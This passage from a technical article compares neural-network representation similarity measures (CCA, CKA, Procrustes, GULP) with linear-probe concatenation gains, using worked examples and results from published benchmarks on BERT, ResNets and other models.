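1. The best weights are w = (1/M) G⁻¹Xᵀz.
2. The predictions are therefore K₁z, where K₁ = (1/M) XG⁻¹Xᵀ. The same steps for Φ2 give K₂z.
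3. Multiplying the two predictions for each input and adding up the products gives zᵀK₁K₂z, the agreement between the readouts.
4. If every input receives an independent random label with mean 0 and variance 1, the average agreement is tr(K₁K₂).

Dividing the average agreement between the two readouts by the geometric mean of each readout's average agreement with itself gives a score between 0 and 1. The choice of G determines which measure this score is. The last column of the table shows how strongly each readout responds to a principal component (a direction in which the features vary) with variance v.

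| Measure | Penalty G | What it reports | Response to a component of variance v |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Σ | Average agreement, normalised | 1 |
| GULP | Σ + λI | Average squared distance between predictions | v/(v + λ) |
| CKA | bI | Average agreement, normalised | v/b |

CKA's readout makes each weight proportional to the feature's covariance with the label, whereas the probes in the concatenation test are fitted to minimise prediction error. In CKA, a component with ten times the standard deviation of another therefore has a hundred times the influence on the predictions. If both representations share the two components, the larger one contributes ten thousand times as much to the agreement.

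The random labels also differ from real ones, because two nearly identical photographs of a car receive unrelated labels, whereas any useful task would give them similar labels. Harvey and colleagues give a more general formula, tr(K₁K_zK₂), in which K_z describes how the labels of different inputs vary together. Setting K_z = zzᵀ restricts the comparison to a single labelling z. They also show that the agreement on the most and least favourable labellings is given by the largest and smallest eigenvalues of (K₁K₂ + K₂K₁)/2.

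### What a small Procrustes distance guarantees

Procrustes distance is not an average over labels, but it limits how far apart the readouts can be. Harvey and colleagues first transform each representation to XG^(−1/2)/√M. For CKA's penalty this only rescales the features, while for the least-squares penalty it gives every direction the same variance. Suppose that tr K₁ = tr K₂ = 1, and let D be the average squared distance between the readouts' predictions. Then

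P⁴/R ≤ D ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R

where R is the participation ratio of K₁ − K₂, the square of the sum of its absolute eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It roughly counts the dimensions in which the two representations differ, and under this scaling it is at least 2.

If P² is 0.01, D is at most 0.02, whatever the dimensions. The converse holds only when R is small. If D is 0.01 and R is 2, P² cannot exceed 0.14. If R is 100, P² lies somewhere between 0.27 and 1, so the clouds can be far apart even though their readouts are close on average. (D cannot exceed 4/R, so with many dimensions it is always small in absolute terms.)

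Procrustes in effect regresses one representation on the other using only rotations and reflections. These maps cannot enlarge a small feature the way a least-squares probe can by giving it a large weight. With the original features, the guarantee covers only the kind of readout associated with CKA.

In practice, CKA behaves much like a regression that can only rotate the features and rescale them all together. Almudévar and Ortega compared layers of simple fully connected networks and found that the R² of this regression accounted for about 94% of the variation in CKA. It also accounted for 91% of the variation in RSA (representational similarity analysis), which correlates the distances between pairs of inputs in the two representations, and 65% of the variation in SVCCA, which applies CCA only to the largest principal components.

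### Scores that disagree with the gains

The table compares three small pairs of representations. The last two columns give the concatenation gains in squared loss for the label shown.

| Φ1 | Φ2 | CCA | CKA | Procrustes, P² | GULP, d² (λ = 0.01) | Label | Φ1 adds to Φ2 | Φ2 adds to Φ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | {a, 0.1b} | 0.71 | 0.99995 | 0.01 | 0.25 | b | 0 | 1 |
| {a, 10c} | {a, 10d} | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 1.98 | 1.96 | a | 0 | 0 |
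| {b} | {b + 0.1a} | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | a | 0.99 | 1 |

In the first pair, only a linear probe on Φ2 can predict b, and it does so perfectly by giving 0.1b a weight of 10. The variance of 0.1b is 0.01, so CKA is 1/√(1 + 0.01²), or 0.99995. Making the extra feature smaller could bring CKA as close to 1 as we like without changing the gain.

Standardising the features would help here but not in general. The earlier representation with the features a + c/10 and a − c/10 also has a CKA of 0.99995 with {a}, even though its features already have equal variances.

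GULP's sensitivity to the extra feature depends on λ. For the first pair, d² is 1 when λ is 0, 0.25 when λ is 0.01 and 0.0001 when λ is 1. A researcher who uses GULP therefore has to choose λ based on how small a feature they want to detect.

The second pair shows the opposite error. Both representations contain a, so they are equivalent for the label a, but their large features, c and d, are unrelated. Each covariance matrix has diagonal entries 1 and 100, and only a contributes to Σ₁₂, so CKA is 1/(1 + 100²), or about 0.0001. This low score describes the geometry correctly but is irrelevant to a label that depends only on a.

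The third pair is a problem even for CCA, which ignores scale. Neither feature predicts a well on its own. The best probe on {b} always outputs 0, and the best probe on {b + 0.1a} has a mean squared output of only 0.01, so their predictions are almost the same. Yet a joint probe recovers a exactly, as it did with {b} and {a + b}. Two readouts can therefore agree because they fail in the same way. Using the label of interest instead of random labels would not solve this, because the comparison would still be between two separate readouts, with no joint one.

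A CKA of 1, or a Procrustes or GULP distance of 0, means that one representation is a rotated, and perhaps rescaled, version of the other. A CCA of 1 means that an invertible linear map connects them, as long as the inputs well outnumber the features. In both cases, the concatenation gain is zero for every label. A score slightly short of perfect does not guarantee this, and the same is true of R². For example, two representations with 2,048 features each that share all but one direction still have a CCA of 0.9995.

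The scores are also symmetric, so for the first pair none of them shows that Φ2 contains everything in Φ1 and more, as the two gains do.

### How well GULP predicts differences between probes

Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested GULP on 37 image classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet. They gave 5,000 images random numerical labels, fitted a ridge regression to each network's features, and measured how much each pair's predictions differed on 3,000 new images. For every ridge penalty λ they tried, GULP with the same λ was the best measure for ranking the pairs by this difference.

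A repeat of the experiment used a real label, the age of a person in a photograph. GULP with a matching λ was far better than the older measures when the regression's penalty was very weak or very strong. For the two penalties in between, GULP with λ = 0.01 did about as well as CKA and Procrustes.

GULP lost its advantage with logistic regression, the cross-entropy probe for two classes. The paper introducing GULP concludes that it does not predict performance on logistic tasks and suggests extending it, though the logistic version has no closed formula. The experiment is weak evidence about real classification because its labels were coin flips. The paper describes the outcome as test accuracy, which varies between networks only by chance when the labels are random. A better reason for caution is that GULP is defined with squared loss, and a feature can be useful under squared loss but useless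 under cross-entropy, as the earlier example with s and s³ showed.

### Probe accuracy as a yardstick

Similarity measures often give conflicting results on real networks, so researchers need an outside standard for choosing between them. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, used the accuracy of linear probes as that standard. They argued that a good measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a representation can be used for and insensitive to other changes.

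In one experiment, Ding and colleagues removed principal components from the last layer of BERT, which had 768, starting with the smallest. A probe on the full layer classified the sentiment of film reviews with 80% accuracy. For each measure, they found the point at which the truncated layer became more distant from the original than the same layer of a BERT trained from another seed was. The version of CCA they used, PWCCA, gives more weight to the correlations that matter most to the representation.

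| Measure | Components removed before the change stood out | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing before CKA changed notably. Ding and colleagues say that CKA does not detect changes outside the top ten principal components. In this layer, about 23 components remained at the threshold.

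In this experiment, concatenating the full layer with the truncated one would restore the 17 points lost to truncation, because the truncated layer is a linear function of the full one. Measured by CKA, the truncation had a smaller effect than changing the random seed.

CCA had the opposite weakness. By PWCCA, the seventh layers of two BERTs with different seeds were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network. By CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than the seventh layer was to the fourth or tenth layer of its own network. By Procrustes, this was true only for layers at least four or five away.

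For a broader comparison, Ding and colleagues took the most accurate representation in each collection as a reference and checked whether representations farther from it also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for language models.

| What varied | Source of the accuracies | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
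| Seed and layer | Probe: sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and number of components | Probe: sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Whole model on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Whole model on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Whole model on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

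Procrustes was close to the best measure in all of these tests, which is why Ding and colleagues recommend it as a foundation for better measures. The fourth row is the most surprising, because distances computed on ordinary sentences partly predicted which models would differ on misleading ones. The last two rows show how limited this predictive ability is.

The benchmark compares separate probe scores, a flaw that matters for the concatenation test. For the label a + b, it would treat the representations {a} and {b} as the same and penalize a measure that correctly reports a large distance between them.

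### Benchmarks since then

The number of measures has continued to grow. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than thirty. It separates representational measures, which compare features, from functional measures, which compare outputs, and argues that each kind gives only a partial view of similarity.

Some of the same researchers then built *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 24 similarity measures with six tests on 14 kinds of network for images, text and graphs. Two tests compare similarity scores with differences in the networks' accuracy and in their individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can group networks by how they were trained: on correct or random labels, with or without a misleading shortcut in the data, and with more or less alteration of the inputs. The last checks whether layers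 further apart in one network receive lower similarity scores.

No measure ranked first for all three types of model. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models. Jaccard similarity ranked first for image models. This little-used measure counts how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both representations. Procrustes consistently ranked in the top half.

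The next table gives results for BERT on film reviews, then for ResNet-18 on a hundred ImageNet categories. Higher is better, and 1 is perfect. The first two rows and the last row are rank correlations, and the other rows measure how well each score separates the groups.

| Test | CKA | Procrustes | GULP | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | −0.36 / 0.02 | −0.33 / −0.02 |
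| Difference in predictions | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | −0.30 / 0.07 | −0.32 / 0.13 |
| Random labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.28 / 0.89 | 0.27 / 0.81 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.30 / 1.00 | 0.32 / 0.99 |
| Altered inputs | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.33 / 0.92 | 0.35 / 0.90 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.45 / 0.53 | 1.00 / 0.11 |

The shortcut test is the most relevant to the concatenation test, because the experimenters controlled which features the networks learned to use. All four measures separated the ResNets almost perfectly but did poorly with BERT, so a measure that works on one kind of network may not work on another.

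GULP's results for BERT are close to those of PWCCA on every test except the last. A small λ would explain this, since GULP approaches CCA as λ shrinks. The negative correlations mean that pairs of BERTs with a larger GULP distance between their features tended to differ less in their predictions. But the networks in the first two tests differ only in their seed, so there is little real variation to detect, and their predictions could differ because of the final classifier as well as the features. Klabunde and colleagues recommend choosing a measure by how it performs on the test that matters most for the application.

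### Criticism from neuroscience

Neuroscientists use the same measures to compare artificial networks with recordings from brains. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* that we can learn little from high scores about how a system is organised inside.

In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, half of them with an extra objective that pushed each hidden unit to specialise in one digit. Both kinds reached about 98.5% accuracy, and both were about equally similar to the ordinary networks by three measures. CKA was 0.976 for both, RSA was 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.961 for the specialised ones, and a score based on Procrustes was 0.950 and 0.941. A measure of how the units' response patterns are arranged was 0.958 for the ordinary networks but 0.502 for the specialised ones.

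This insensitivity is partly by design, because CKA and Procrustes are meant to be invariant to rotations. A rotation can turn units that each respond to one digit into units that respond to mixtures of digits. Linear probes are also invariant to rotations, so the concatenation test would not detect this change either. That is a limitation for someone tracing a network's circuits, but it is correct behaviour if the question is what a linear reader can use.

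One of the differences was in accuracy on strongly blurred digits, where the ordinary networks scored 31.8% and the specialised ones 28.2%. Probes trained and tested on blurred digits could show whether the features themselves differ in usable information on such digits. Bertram and colleagues say that their results "do not invalidate" the standard measures but limit the conclusions those measures can support.

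A feature's variance may also have little to do with its importance. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) cites work by Lampinen and colleagues in which simple features took up more of a representation than complex ones. CKA gives the greatest weight to whatever varies most, so two networks could score highly because they share simple features, even if their complex features differ.

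The choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compared 27 representations of speech with the known acoustic arrangement of vowels in fifteen languages. Under RSA, pre-trained speech models matched that arrangement better than simple spectral features did, by about 0.055. Changing which vowels were included, but not how many, moved this gap by 0.146 on average, while going from five vowels to twenty-eight moved it by only 0.005. CKA and Procrustes gave a gap of the same sign and similar size. A study that reports a similarity score should therefore describe its inputs as carefully as a probing study describes its labels.

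### Which measure answers which question

The label-free measures are most useful for sorting many layers or networks before any labels are available. They also take little compute. Boix-Adserà and colleagues computed GULP for 66 pairs of ImageNet networks, twice and at many sample sizes, in 11 minutes on one GPU. With 2,000 images or more, two independent estimates differed by less than 2% on average. CCA needs more inputs than features, because otherwise weighted sums of the features can match almost any values and the correlations all approach 1.

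None of the scores can replace the test when a particular label matters. The table compares the scores with the concatenation test and with the regression and stitching methods.

| Measure | Question it answers | Labels needed | Direction | Sensitivity to feature scale | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation test | Does one representation improve the best linear prediction of this label from the other? | Yes | A separate gain each way | None, if each penalty is well tuned | Three probes per label, and many labelled examples |
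| Regression (R²) | How much of one representation's variance can the other predict? | No | A separate score each way | Large features of the predicted representation dominate | One least-squares fit each way |
| Stitching | Can the later layers of one network work with the other's features? | Usually | A separate penalty each way | None for an unrestricted linear map | A trained map for every cut |
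| CCA | How many linear directions do the representations share? | No | Symmetric | None | Covariances and two matrix inverses |
| CKA | Do the directions of highest variance match? | No | Symmetric | Very strong | Covariances only |
| Procrustes | How closely can a rotation align the two clouds of points? | No | Symmetric | Strong | Covariances and one singular value decomposition |
| GULP | How far apart are ridge predictions, taken over all labels? | No | Symmetric | Depends on λ | Covariances and two matrix inverses for each λ |
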